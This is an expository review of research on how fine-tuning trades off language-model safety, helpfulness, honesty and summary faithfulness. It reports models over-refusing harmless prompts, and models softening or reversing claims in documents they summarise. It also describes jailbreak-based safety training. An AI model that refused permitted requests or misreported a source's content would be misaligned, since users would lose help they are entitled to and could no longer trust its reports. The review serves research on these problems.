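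The safety data did almost no harm to performance on ordinary benchmarks. Accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions, was 77.16% without safety examples and 77.09% with 2,000. The win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 30.17% to 33.00%, a change within the margin of error. But Bianchi and colleagues also asked 50 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", from an early version of the XSTest test. With 2,000 safety examples, the model gave overcautious responses to more than half of them.

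Results from the same model therefore support both sides of the apparent disagreement. A researcher who looked only at the benchmarks would have reported no interference. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few prompts like those in XSTest, an explanation that also fits the theory of spillover.

### Safety data that makes a model less safe

Training for helpfulness can also weaken safety. Companies often take a model that already refuses harmful requests and fine-tune it for a narrow task, which weakens the refusals. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by adding one safety example for every 100 task examples. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions, programming and translation. The table shows the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get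 an unsafe response, averaged over three safety tests and all seven tasks. BeaverTails and Aegis are public safety datasets.

| Model | Task data only | Random BeaverTails | Random Aegis | Selected BeaverTails | Selected Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 20.24% | 59.23% | 7.50% | 13.70% | 4.31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.06% | 50.08% | 13.77% | 12.29% | 4.64% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.75% | 88.31% | 37.77% | 62.43% | 29.96% |

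Random examples from Aegis made every model safer, but the same number from BeaverTails made every model less safe than adding no safety data. Some responses in BeaverTails go along with the harmful request. In one, someone asks how to slip an insect into another person's food, and the response begins to suggest a way. A random sample from this dataset therefore trains the model both to refuse harmful requests and to help with them, which is close to the label conflict described earlier.

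The last two columns show the results of a selection method that looks for examples the model still needs. Zhang and colleagues first record the model's internal activations on 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers and average each group, layer by layer. Any other response gets a refusal score, which is its similarity to the average refusal minus its similarity to the average harmful answer. For each candidate prompt, they then compute

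$$\text{score of the dataset's response} - \text{score of the model's own response}$$

and keep the examples with the largest differences. These are prompts where the dataset refuses and the model currently doesn't.

Part of the improvement comes from throwing out bad examples, because the method considers only refusals in the first place. A competing method that also kept only refusals, and balanced them across types of harm, reached 27.89% for Llama on BeaverTails. That is less than half the rate for random examples, but about twice the 13.70% in the table. (A second table in the same paper gives 17.19% for the selected examples, which doesn't change the ranking.)

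Zhang and colleagues ran a simpler experiment that separates the choice of prompts from the quality of the responses. They divided harmful prompts from Aegis into those the model already refused and those it answered, and paired all of them with the same one-sentence refusal. Training on the prompts the model had answered gave lower attack success rates in all three models. This agrees with the spillover formula, where an example's effect depends on the model's error.

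The safety data usually changed task accuracy by less than two percentage points. The exceptions include Mistral's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which fell from 54.36% to 50.27% with random BeaverTails examples.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of safety data while training on GSM8K, and measured over-refusal with XSTest. Safer models generally refused more harmless prompts. More safety data didn't always make a model safer. A larger share of BeaverTails made the models less safe. A little Aegis data sharply reduced the attack success rate, but adding more sometimes raised it again. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model can overfit to the particular risks in a safety dataset, but they didn't test this explanation.

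### Adding harmless prompts that look like attacks

The theory predicts that adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, paired with proper answers, should reduce over-refusal but also somewhat reduce safety early in training. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) is a clean test of this on two safety-trained Llama models, with 8 and 3 billion parameters.

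The researchers started with 5,000 jailbreaks, which are harmful requests wrapped in role-play or hypothetical stories to get past a model's refusals. The model answered each jailbreak 64 times, and three classifiers voted on whether each answer was harmful. The researchers kept the jailbreaks that succeeded in some but not all attempts, which left 2,388 for the larger model. They used one of the model's own safe answers to each jailbreak as the training target. One training set contained the half of the jailbreaks that had succeeded most often, and another contained a random half.

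They then made a second version of each set by alternating the jailbreaks with an equal number of harmless prompts that have the same elaborate style, paired with answers that the model had given without refusing. The jailbreaks, their target answers and their order stayed the same. A control model trained only on ordinary harmless prompts. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

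| Training data | Successful jailbreaks | Refusals of harmless jailbreak-style prompts (two tests) | Refusals of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 11.5% | 22.4%, 20.2% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary prompts only | 12.8% | 32.4%, 28.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest jailbreaks | 2.1% | 83.8%, 80.4% | 32.0% |
| Random jailbreaks | 3.1% | 78.6%, 74.3% | 35.7% |
| Hardest, with harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49.0%, 51.2% | 14.3% |
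| Random, with harmless prompts | 7.9% | 30.0%, 39.8% | 16.7% |

Training on jailbreaks alone made the model refuse most harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Training on ordinary prompts as a control raised these refusals by only 8 to 10 percentage points, so fine-tuning itself was not the main cause. Adding harmless prompts to the jailbreak training data reduced refusals from 74–84% to 30–51%, but successful jailbreaks rose by 3.0 points with the hardest prompts and 4.8 points with random ones.

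Gupta and colleagues describe the loss of safety as modest, and on most of their tests it was. On a set of blatantly harmful requests, the mixed models gave unsafe responses at most 0.1% of the time. But on a separate set of adversarial prompts, the model trained on random jailbreaks and harmless prompts failed 4.4% of the time, compared with 3.2% for the starting model, so it was worse at both objectives on that test.

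Among the mixed models, the one trained on the hardest jailbreaks was safer but refused more harmless prompts, so choosing hard examples did not remove the trade-off between safety and helpfulness. This complicates the case for training on examples that target a model's weaknesses, because Zhang and colleagues judged such examples mainly by attack success, which does not measure refusals of harmless prompts.

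Gupta and colleagues trained for less than one pass through their data, so more training might remove some of the remaining over-refusal, as it did in the two-weight model. They also used a single random seed, and both models were from the Llama family.

An earlier attempt to add lookalikes went much worse. In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) took the alarming words from 1,000 harmful prompts, generated 3,335 harmless prompts containing the same words, and used another language model, Mixtral, to write the answers. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with these lookalikes was less safe than one trained without them. When the researchers increased the penalty for harmful responses, the model began to answer in languages other than English.

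Lu and colleagues connect this to evidence that training on AI-generated text degrades language models. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the Alpaca answers in the rest of their training data were AI-generated too. The loss of safety is more likely due to the proportions, since their mixture had more than three lookalikes for every harmful prompt, whereas Gupta and colleagues used one. The switch to other languages probably resulted more from their unusual training loss, which pushed the model away from harmful responses without providing alternatives.

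### Over-refusal without refusals

This loss also allowed Lu and colleagues to test a common explanation of over-refusal, which is that models refuse too much because they have trained on too many refusals. Their safety data contained harmful prompts and harmful responses, but no refusals at all. On the ordinary examples they used the usual SFT loss. On the harmful ones, each token of the response contributed

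$$-\Big\lVert e(y_t)-\sum_{v} p_\theta(v)\,e(v)\Big\rVert^2$$

where $y_t$ is the harmful response's next token, $p_\theta(v)$ is the probability that the model gives to token *v* at that point, and $e(v)$ is the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model, scaled to length 1. The sum is the average embedding of the model's predictions. Making the loss smaller pushes this average away from the harmful token, and from tokens with similar meanings as well.

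The method needed little data. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way with 100 harmful examples gave 5 harmful responses to 178 prompts asking for hateful content. A model trained on 100 safe responses with the method of Bianchi and colleagues gave 70. But the first model still over-refused. As training went on, both safety and refusals of harmless XSTest prompts increased. When Lu and colleagues plotted safety against these refusals, models trained with and without refusals fell on the same curve. They conclude that refusals in the training data are not the reason for over-refusal.

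The experiment shows that over-refusal can arise without refusals in the training data. When training makes a harmful answer less likely, the lost probability has to go to other responses, and refusals are an obvious candidate because the model has probably seen many of them in pretraining. Refusals can then become more likely on harmless prompts too. The experiment doesn't rule out an effect from the wording of refusals when the data does include them, and later work found a large one.

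In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful ones. A typical safe response opens with a stock phrase such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then explains what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim kept the harmful prompts the same and edited only the responses, removing, moving or replacing the opening phrase and changing how specific the explanation was. The table gives the share of prompts that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered, counting partial refusals as failures to answer.

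| Safety responses in the training data | Harmful prompts answered (two tests) | Harmless lookalikes answered (two tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 2%, 4% | 44%, 46% |
| Refusal in 15 varied wordings, then explanation | 2%, 2% | 55%, 55% |
| Explanation only | 2%, 6% | 71%, 60% |
| Explanation only, naming the requested action | 4%, 5% | 80%, 72% |

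Removing the stock refusal raised the share of XSTest prompts that the model answered from 39% to 71%, with only a small increase in harmful answers. On four sets of harder attacks, the share of harmful answers averaged 21% with the stock refusal and 20% without it.

The "Thank you for asking!" row is the most surprising, since a polite phrase with no hint of refusal did almost as much damage as an apology. A fixed opening is the same for every harmful prompt, so a model can learn to produce it from whatever those prompts have in common, including alarming words. An explanation of why counterfeiting is illegal, by contrast, depends on what the user asked for. Kim and Kim interpret their results roughly this way.

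They tested this idea by adding the stock refusal only to responses whose prompts contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless "shoot" questions, down from 88%, while other questions were mostly unaffected. The evidence is weaker for some other words. The answer rate for "money" questions fell from 60% to 36% when the refusals were attached to "money", but it also fell to 42% when they were attached to any of the other words. For "kill", the rate fell from 82% to 76%, a difference of three questions out of fifty.

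*Think Before Refusal* (2025) reports a similar benefit from training models to reflect on the safety of a request before refusing it. As the share of safety examples with such reflections rose from 0 to 100% in steps of 10%, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model refused fewer and fewer harmless requests, without becoming less safe. Together with Kim and Kim's results, this supports Bai and colleagues' guess that their models needed to see better responses to harmful requests. It also means that changing the training responses can improve on the curve Lu and colleagues found, giving a model nearly the same level of safety with far fewer needless refusals.

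### Why developers' results look different

In the best-known report of little interference, Meta held the helpfulness data for *Llama 2* (2023) at about 900,000 examples and increased the safety data from none to about 100,000. Bianchi and colleagues summarize the result as showing that, with enough helpfulness data, the safety data had no significant effect on helpfulness. Meta ran this experiment in the reinforcement learning stage, so it isn't direct evidence about SFT.

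Meta measured helpfulness as an average reward-model score on a general test set, and such an average can hide over-refusal. If 1% of the test prompts resemble harmful requests and the model starts refusing half of them, it fails on only 0.5% of the test. That loss could be too small to distinguish from noise, but a user who regularly asks about medication or computer security would notice the refusals immediately. The Llama 2 result is therefore compatible with that of Bianchi and colleagues, who found frequent over-refusal despite flat benchmark scores.

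*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), an OpenAI paper that also concerns reinforcement learning, measured over-refusal directly and did find interference. A larger share of safety prompts made the model safer but slightly increased over-refusal. Changing the ratio of prompts it should refuse to prompts it should answer produced a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. But adding prompts that call for a gentle, sympathetic refusal improved the style of those refusals without harming other safety behaviour. As in Kim and Kim's experiments, the kind of response mattered as well as the number of refusals.

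Model size explains some of the variation. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta compared safety violations and false refusals across many SFT mixtures. Its 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter model to reach comparable safety. If more safety data also means more spillover, small models would be affected more, because they need more of it and are worse at telling prompts apart. After mixed training, Gupta and colleagues' smaller model refused 52–72% of jailbreak-style harmless prompts, compared with 30–51% for the larger one. However, the smaller model was also easier to jailbreak at the start, so size may not be the only reason. Size also can't explain why Zhang and colleagues' three models, all about equally large, behaved so differently. Before any fine-tuning, Mistral gave unsafe responses to 65.5% of the prompts in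 one test, compared with 12.75% for Llama and 9.5% for Qwen.

The quality of the data can matter more than its amount. *MART* (2023), which describes a method for finding harmful prompts automatically, varied the amount of safety data by changing how good a response had to be to enter the training set. More data did not consistently give better results, because a lower standard let in worse examples. Both safety and helpfulness stayed fairly stable across the range. Because quantity and quality changed together, this experiment can't show what more data of the same quality would do. The opposite effects of BeaverTails and Aegis in Zhang and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence, because the number of examples was the same.

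Researchers also use different prompts to test over-refusal, and the choice of prompts can change the result more than the choice of training data. After Gupta and colleagues trained their larger model on the hardest jailbreaks, it refused about 80% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak but only 32% of plain ones.

Safety training depends on this kind of spillover, because a few hundred examples can protect a model against harmful requests it has never seen only if refusal spreads to similar prompts. Bianchi and colleagues safety-trained some models on harmful questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", and others on the same requests phrased as instructions, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." The models trained on questions were more likely to comply with harmful instructions, apparently because the change of form weakened the effect.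 A developer who wants less over-refusal therefore has to limit where refusal spreads without stopping it altogether.

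## Experiments on honesty and faithfulness

SFT can make a model less honest even if every example is true. Suppose an annotator looks up an obscure botanist and writes that she was born in 1847. A model that has never learned this may spread its probability over dozens of years and give 1847 only 5%. The error that drives the update is then 0.95, compared with 0.1 for a fact the model already gives 90%. Unfamiliar facts therefore tend to change the weights more than familiar ones. The model can't work out the year from the prompt, so for questions about other obscure botanists, it may learn only to state a precise year.

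A model that already knows the fact in a training sentence would learn from it to report what it knows, while a less informed model would learn to assert what it doesn't know. Checking a dataset for accuracy is therefore not enough to tell whether it encourages honesty. Aiming for helpfulness adds to the problem, because judges tend to prefer detailed answers, which are more likely to include something the model didn't know.

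### New facts and old knowledge

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the already common conjecture that training a model on facts it doesn't know encourages it to hallucinate, or present false statements as fact. They fine-tuned a model on short factual questions and varied the share whose answers it didn't know. The model learned the unfamiliar answers much more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, its errors on other questions rose roughly in proportion. Stopping training early avoided much of the damage, and so did replacing the unfamiliar answers with "I don't know".

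Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment and looked for the cause. They asked a model each question many times, with different sample questions in the prompt, and counted a fact as known if the model was consistently right and unknown if it never was. They then trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on other facts it had known. Accuracy on these other facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they trained only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, the model learned the question format but almost none of the unknown facts, and it kept 93% of the facts it had known. The damage therefore came from learning new facts, not from fine-tuning itself.

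Fine-tuning on new facts could make the model less accurate on old ones because it learns to guess, because it runs out of storage capacity, or because the new facts disturb similar old ones. To separate these causes, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had city-like names, such as "Bergadena", and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, the city-like names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the codes never reduced it by more than 4. With 10,000 facts, names that were part city and part code had intermediate effects, and accuracy fell more when the model's representations of the names before training were more similar to those of real cities.

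This is strong evidence against a shortage of space, since the model had to store the codes too. It also fits the role of similarity in the spillover formula. Kaplan and colleagues also count it as evidence against the guessing explanation, but their test can't show whether the model had learned to guess. All the test questions were about facts the model had known, and a model that had learned to guess could still get those right. Guessing would show up on questions the model had never been able to answer.

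The effect was smaller with ordinary instruction data. After training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, the same Qwen model did much better on a test of general helpfulness, but its factual accuracy fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. That was 7.4 points below the best result from any training run, so comparing it only with the starting model leaves out most of the loss. A penalty on changes in the model's output probabilities avoided most of this loss without making the model less helpful, so the loss here was due to interference rather than a trade-off.

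### Informative answers and true answers

Chat models write paragraphs that can mix familiar and unfamiliar claims. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on different versions of the same data. Their main dataset, LFRQA, contains long human-written answers full of specialist detail. They used between 10% and 100% of it, with or without LIMA, a small set of examples chosen for helpfulness.

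Wu and colleagues also made a version without the unfamiliar claims. GPT-4o split each answer into single claims, and the researchers scored the uncertainty of each claim using the model's own probabilities. A token's score is the probability of tokens that preserve the meaning, divided by the total probability of tokens that either preserve or contradict it. If the model gives "1847" a probability of 20% and other birth years a total of 60%, the token scores 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The uncertainty of a claim is 1 minus the product of its tokens' scores. The researchers removed the most uncertain quarter of the claims, and GPT-4o joined the rest into a new answer.

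To measure truthfulness, they had the models write 500 biographies and 500 descriptions of subjects with no Wikipedia page, and checked what percentage of the claims were true. To measure helpfulness, GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a model trained only on LIMA. A score of 50 means the two were equally good. These are the results of ordinary fine-tuning:

| Training data | Biographies: true claims | Biographies: helpfulness | Other subjects: true claims | Other subjects: helpfulness |
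|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of LFRQA | 56.5% | 22.1 | 82.2% | 29.7 |
| All of LFRQA | 50.2% | 15.6 | 73.8% | 22.0 |
| 10% of LFRQA, with LIMA | 51.0% | 34.7 | 79.4% | 32.8 |
| All of LFRQA, with LIMA | 46.8% | 26.3 | 73.0% | 28.4 |
| LIMA only | 44.4% | 50.0 | 77.4% | 50.0 |

Adding LIMA made the answers more helpful but reduced their truthfulness by 0.7 to 5.6 percentage points in these rows. Removing the unfamiliar claims made the answers more truthful but less helpful. Both changes were statistically significant. More LFRQA data made the models less helpful and less truthful. Without the unfamiliar claims, however, more data made the models more truthful, which suggests that those claims caused the drop in truthfulness.

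Wu and colleagues' measures of helpfulness and truthfulness probably exaggerate the conflict between them. They told the helpfulness judge to ignore correctness, so an invented detail could raise an answer's score. They scored truthfulness as the percentage of claims that are true, which favours answers with fewer claims. An answer with 40 true claims out of 50 scores 80%, while one with 60 out of 80 scores 75%, despite containing more true information. Removing claims also shortened the training answers and replaced human writing with GPT-4o's, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole loss of helpfulness.

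The UNIT method leaves each training answer unchanged and adds a final section listing the answer's uncertain claims. If there are more than ten, a warning that most of the answer is unreliable replaces the list. If there are none, a statement of confidence replaces it. When this section was removed before scoring, the answers were generally not significantly less helpful or truthful than those of ordinary models. The exception was training on LIMA alone, where UNIT had only 171 suitable examples to modify. In that case, the share of true claims about subjects outside Wikipedia fell from 77.4% to 67.6%.

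The models learned to predict their own uncertainty fairly well. Wu and colleagues averaged the share of uncertain claims that a model flagged and the share of certain claims that it left alone, so random flagging would score 50%. Models trained on LFRQA, with or without LIMA, scored 59% to 72%. But when they scored the flags on how well they separated false claims from true ones, no model scored above 55%. Even the best cutoff for the uncertainty measure would have reached only about 62%.

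UNIT therefore shows that a model can learn to give detailed answers and express doubt, because one response can do both. UNIT doesn't make the details more accurate, and its warnings are only slightly better than chance at finding the errors. The researchers removed the list of doubts before judging helpfulness, so the results don't show whether readers would find the list useful or tiresome.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

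Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Alignment for Honesty*. They define an honest model as one that answers the questions it can and admits when it can't. They asked a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model 8,000 trivia questions, ten times each, and used the results to write the training responses. In the simplest version, the target was the model's own correct answer if it had given one in any of the ten attempts, and "I don't know" otherwise. Another version also began the correct answers with a phrase expressing confidence, such as "I'm absolutely certain", chosen according to how often the model had been right.

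A third version used all ten attempts as separate examples and replaced only the wrong ones with "I don't know", deliberately giving some questions conflicting labels. If the model matches the proportions in its data, how often it answers rather than saying "I don't know" should reflect how reliable it is on each question. The first results column below covers questions that the model got wrong or declined both before and after training. The second covers questions it had originally answered correctly.

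| Training responses | Said "I don't know" when unable to answer | Declined questions it had answered correctly | Accuracy | Helpfulness on other tasks (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0% | 0% | 73.7% | 8.62 |
| Correct answer to every question | 0% | 0% | 71.5% | – |
| "I don't know" after ten failures | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% | – |
| The same, with confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% | 8.61 |
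| Ten separate attempts | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% | 8.56 |

The helpfulness scores, which GPT-4 assigned, hardly changed, and Yang and colleagues conclude that honesty barely reduces helpfulness. But they tested helpfulness on tasks such as summarising, creative writing and general communication, where a model has little reason to say that it doesn't know. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, tested it on requests for facts about obscure people and things. The drawback of caution in Yang and colleagues' experiment appears in a separate measure, the share of questions a model used to get right but now declines. For the most cautious model, this share was 15.9%, and it was 24.4% on a second set of questions from a different source.

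The two studies also define honesty differently. Yang and colleagues reward a model for admitting ignorance, while Wu and colleagues count how many of its claims are true. Yang and colleagues started with a chat assistant and trained it largely on its own answers, whereas Wu and colleagues trained a base model on new human writing. The results are therefore compatible. Training a model to admit ignorance need not make it write worse stories, but it does make the model withhold some correct answers.

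The second row of the table directly tests whether training on true examples can do harm. It used the same questions as the third row, about a quarter of which the model had failed before training, but trained the model on the correct answers to those it had failed. Accuracy on 1,000 other questions that the original model could answer fell to 87.7%, compared with 95.9% when the model was trained to say "I don't know" to the questions it had failed. Yang and colleagues suggest that the correct answers taught the model to make things up. The disturbance of old facts that Kaplan and colleagues found would explain the result equally well.

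### Summaries that change the source

Summaries need a different kind of honesty, called faithfulness, which means reporting what a document claims even if the claim is false. This can conflict with training a model to avoid spreading dangerous or offensive falsehoods. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh et al., 2026) tests how models handle the conflict, using 940 pairs of documents of about 264 words each. The documents in a pair differ only in one claim, which each presents as the finding of a large study. For example, one says that infants should sleep on their backs, which is standard medical advice, and the other says on their stomachs.

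The researchers asked each model for a one-sentence summary, and another model judged whether the summary reported the claim at full strength. The summary could add a separate note of disagreement, but it could not soften, correct or reverse the claim, or refuse to report it. The judge's verdict on faithfulness matched the majority vote of five human annotators on all 100 outputs in a sample. The main result is how much the share of faithful summaries differs between claims the model agrees with and claims it disagrees with.

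All 22 models tested were less faithful to claims they disagreed with, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap averaged 30.7 points for documents that might trigger safety training, which covered health, science and social groups. It was 16.8 points for harmless errors in facts and mathematics, and close to zero for contested opinions. Models therefore also alter harmless claims, apparently because they are confident about the right answer.

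Within every family, larger models had larger gaps. The gap rose from 7.2 points in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 26.1 in the 70-billion-parameter version, and from 10.7 points in the smaller Gemma 3 model to 13.5 in the larger. Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose size is not public, had the largest gap at 32.3 points. When the researchers asked the models to give the study's conclusion exactly as the document stated it, most models did better, but Claude's gap rose to 45.4 points.

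This seems to conflict with the prediction that larger models suffer less from interference, since a large model should be able to tell a request for a summary from a request for medical advice. But that prediction applied only to the training data, which may contain few faithful summaries of false documents. A larger model also recognises more falsehoods, so it has more opportunities to intervene.

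A test on 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation gave milder results. When asked directly for a summary, the seven models altered 37% to 46% of the posts, mostly by softening the claims. Only 2 of 4,592 responses reversed a claim. Softening is also less clearly a fault here, because "the user claims" is a fair description of a social media post. The posts had no accurate counterparts, so the test doesn't measure how often the models would have softened true claims.

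### Which stage of training is responsible?

For two families of open models, Zahraei and colleagues could test versions from successive stages of training. The last stage was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The table shows the gap in percentage points:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
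| Tulu 3, 70 billion | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap at least doubled during DPO in all four models. After SFT alone, the larger Tulu model had a slightly smaller gap than the smaller one, so size by itself doesn't explain the difference between the final versions. The kind of error also changed. On documents that might trigger safety training, the larger Tulu model reversed the claim in 6.2% of its summaries after SFT and in 46.9% after DPO. Someone reading one of these summaries would correctly learn that infants should sleep on their backs, but would wrongly believe that the document gave this advice. A moderator using the summaries to look for dangerous documents would miss this one.

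These comparisons show when the gap grew but not why, because the developers changed both the training data and the loss between the SFT and DPO versions. To separate their effects, someone would have to train one copy of the SFT model with DPO and another with SFT on the preferred responses from the same pairs. None of the 22 models was a base model, so part of the gap measured after SFT may have existed before it.

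Zahraei and colleagues partly separated the causes by changing the data and keeping the method. They trained their own 8-billion-parameter models with the Tulu recipe, once with all the data and once without the examples that showed safety behaviour, repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the amount of data the same. On the documents that might trigger safety training, removing those examples reduced the gap from 17.1 to 14.9 points after SFT and from 40.4 to 32.9 points after DPO. More than four-fifths of the gap remained, even though the model's score on safety tests fell from 80.1 to 48.4. Safety data therefore seem to contribute to the problem without being its main source, although the researchers call safety training a primary driver of unfaithfulness in these areas.

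The researchers suggest that preference pairs teach models to avoid faithful summaries of objectionable sources. Results from the Tulu project's reward model give this limited support. The model scored the faithful response higher in 78.6% of pairs on safety topics, which is still a large majority but less than the 97.4% on contested opinions. In most pairs about simple factual errors, it scored the unfaithful response higher.

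In another experiment, Zahraei and colleagues started from the released Tulu SFT model and reran DPO with 1,119 pairs in which the faithful summary was the preferred response. This model's gap was 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the released DPO model under the same conditions. DPO therefore does not have to produce such a large gap, although training on so few pairs may also have changed the model less. The researchers did not test whether the new model still refused harmful requests or performed well on other tasks.

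A summary can be both faithful and safe if the model reports a dangerous claim and then adds that it is false. One of the Gemma models often did this. When the researchers told it to be faithful and to add no judgement of its own, it stopped adding these warnings and instead altered many of the claims it had previously reported with one. As a result, its share of faithful summaries of prejudiced claims fell from 86.9% to 60.6%.

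## Comparisons of training order and training method

When a model gets worse at one objective while learning another, the cause may be a conflict between the objectives, the order of training, or the training method. The results on faithful summaries don't show which, because the developers changed both the data and the loss when they moved from SFT to DPO. Experiments that vary the order or the method can separate these explanations, though few vary only one thing at a time.

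### Safety training after reasoning training

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers can make one by training a chat model on worked solutions, but this tends to weaken the model's refusals. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested in *Safety Tax* whether later safety training repairs them. They fine-tuned all the weights of s1.1, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, for five passes through 1,000 safety examples. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, every example has the same short chain of thought followed by a refusal. The examples in the other, SafeChain, contain long chains of thought about the request.

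| Model | Reasoning accuracy (average of three tests) | Harmful answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training, then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training, then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training more than tripled the share of harmful answers. Safety training with DirectRefusal then almost eliminated them but lowered reasoning accuracy by 31 points. This left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from, so the safety training removed more reasoning ability than the reasoning training had added.

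Huang and colleagues conclude that training in this sequence seems to make a trade-off unavoidable. But the two goals do not strictly conflict, since a model can refuse to help with a burglary and still solve an equation. More likely, five passes through the same short chain of thought taught the model to reason less on every task, including mathematics. The smaller loss with SafeChain fits this explanation. Fine-tuning the model on harmless questions with equally short chains of thought would test it directly, but the researchers did not try this.

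The researchers repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models that started from the same chat model, and tested them on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Training on SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by only 1 point. The researchers suspect the drop was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples. Others have pursued this idea by rewriting safety data in the model's own style. But the DeepSeek model's harmful answers also fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The third model, LIMO, lost 8 points on GPQA and became no safer, with harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%. The safety gained for each point of reasoning lost evidently varies between models.

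Safety training came last in all of these runs. The experiment shows that a second stage can do a lot of damage, but it included no model trained in the reverse order or on both datasets together, so it does not show how much of that damage a different order would prevent.

### Why a sequence can end in the wrong place

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, analysed training with DPO on one dataset followed by SFT on another. They measured success by a weighted sum of the two losses. They proved that, for some pairs of datasets, this sequence leaves the sum above its minimum by an amount that doesn't shrink to zero, however long the two stages run. The result holds for any positive weights.

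The theorem assumes that the stages have equal lengths and that the model scores each response by adding up fixed, bounded features, each multiplied by a trainable weight. A language model fits this description if the developer trains only its output layer. The theorem doesn't cover other kinds of fine-tuning, though it may still be a rough guide to them.

The proof needs only one pair of datasets that goes wrong, and the researchers build it from a model with a single weight, θ. There is one DPO prompt and one SFT prompt, and the losses simplify to

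$$L_{\text{DPO}}=\log(1+e^{\,5+\theta/2}),\qquad L_{\text{SFT}}=\log(1+e^{-\theta/2})$$

The first loss falls as θ decreases and the second falls as θ increases.

| θ | DPO loss | SFT loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | 0.08 | 7.50 | 3.79 |
| −5 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| 0 | 5.01 | 0.69 | 2.85 |
| 5 | 7.50 | 0.08 | 3.79 |

The average of the DPO and SFT losses is lowest at θ = −5. Suppose training starts at θ = 0. The DPO stage lowers θ quickly at first, then more and more slowly after θ passes −10, because the DPO loss is small by then. The SFT stage raises θ again and doesn't slow down much until θ approaches 0, so in the same number of steps it carries θ past 0, where the average loss is at least 0.27 above its minimum. Longer training doesn't help, because the last stage always has enough steps to undo the first.

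The labels do not conflict, because the two prompts are different, but a single weight, θ, controls both responses, so the model cannot adjust one without changing the other. Any change in θ improves one loss and worsens the other, so every value of θ is on the Pareto front. The sequence therefore ends on the front, at a point that favors one objective over the other. A large network has many more weights with which to separate the prompts, and the theorem does not show how often real datasets behave like the example.

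### Alternating between objectives

An alternative is to train on both losses at every step, but this takes extra time and memory. Fernando and colleagues propose two methods that use less of each. One of them, ALRIGHT, randomly chooses one loss before each step, picking DPO with a probability that the developer sets. On average, its steps are the same as steps on the weighted sum of the losses. Under the theorem's assumptions, the expected gap after *T* steps shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log T/\sqrt{T}$, so it approaches zero as *T* grows.

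MAXRIGHT measures how far each loss is above the lowest value that training on that loss alone can reach, multiplies each distance by the developer's weight for that loss, and trains on the loss with the larger result. The developer has to estimate the two lowest values beforehand. To save time, the method can evaluate both losses only once every few steps and use the last known values in between.

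The researchers tested these methods on Llama 3 8B with low-rank adapters. The SFT data were general instructions with answers by GPT-4, and the DPO data came from a version of Anthropic's preference dataset. The researchers divided the training between SFT and DPO in three ways. The win rates below compare the models' responses with those in the preference dataset. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

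| Method | Win rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One loss after the other | 57–66% | 72.7–73.2% |
| Both losses at every step | 82–88% | 72.3–73.5% |
| ALRIGHT | 86–88% | 72.7–75.5% |
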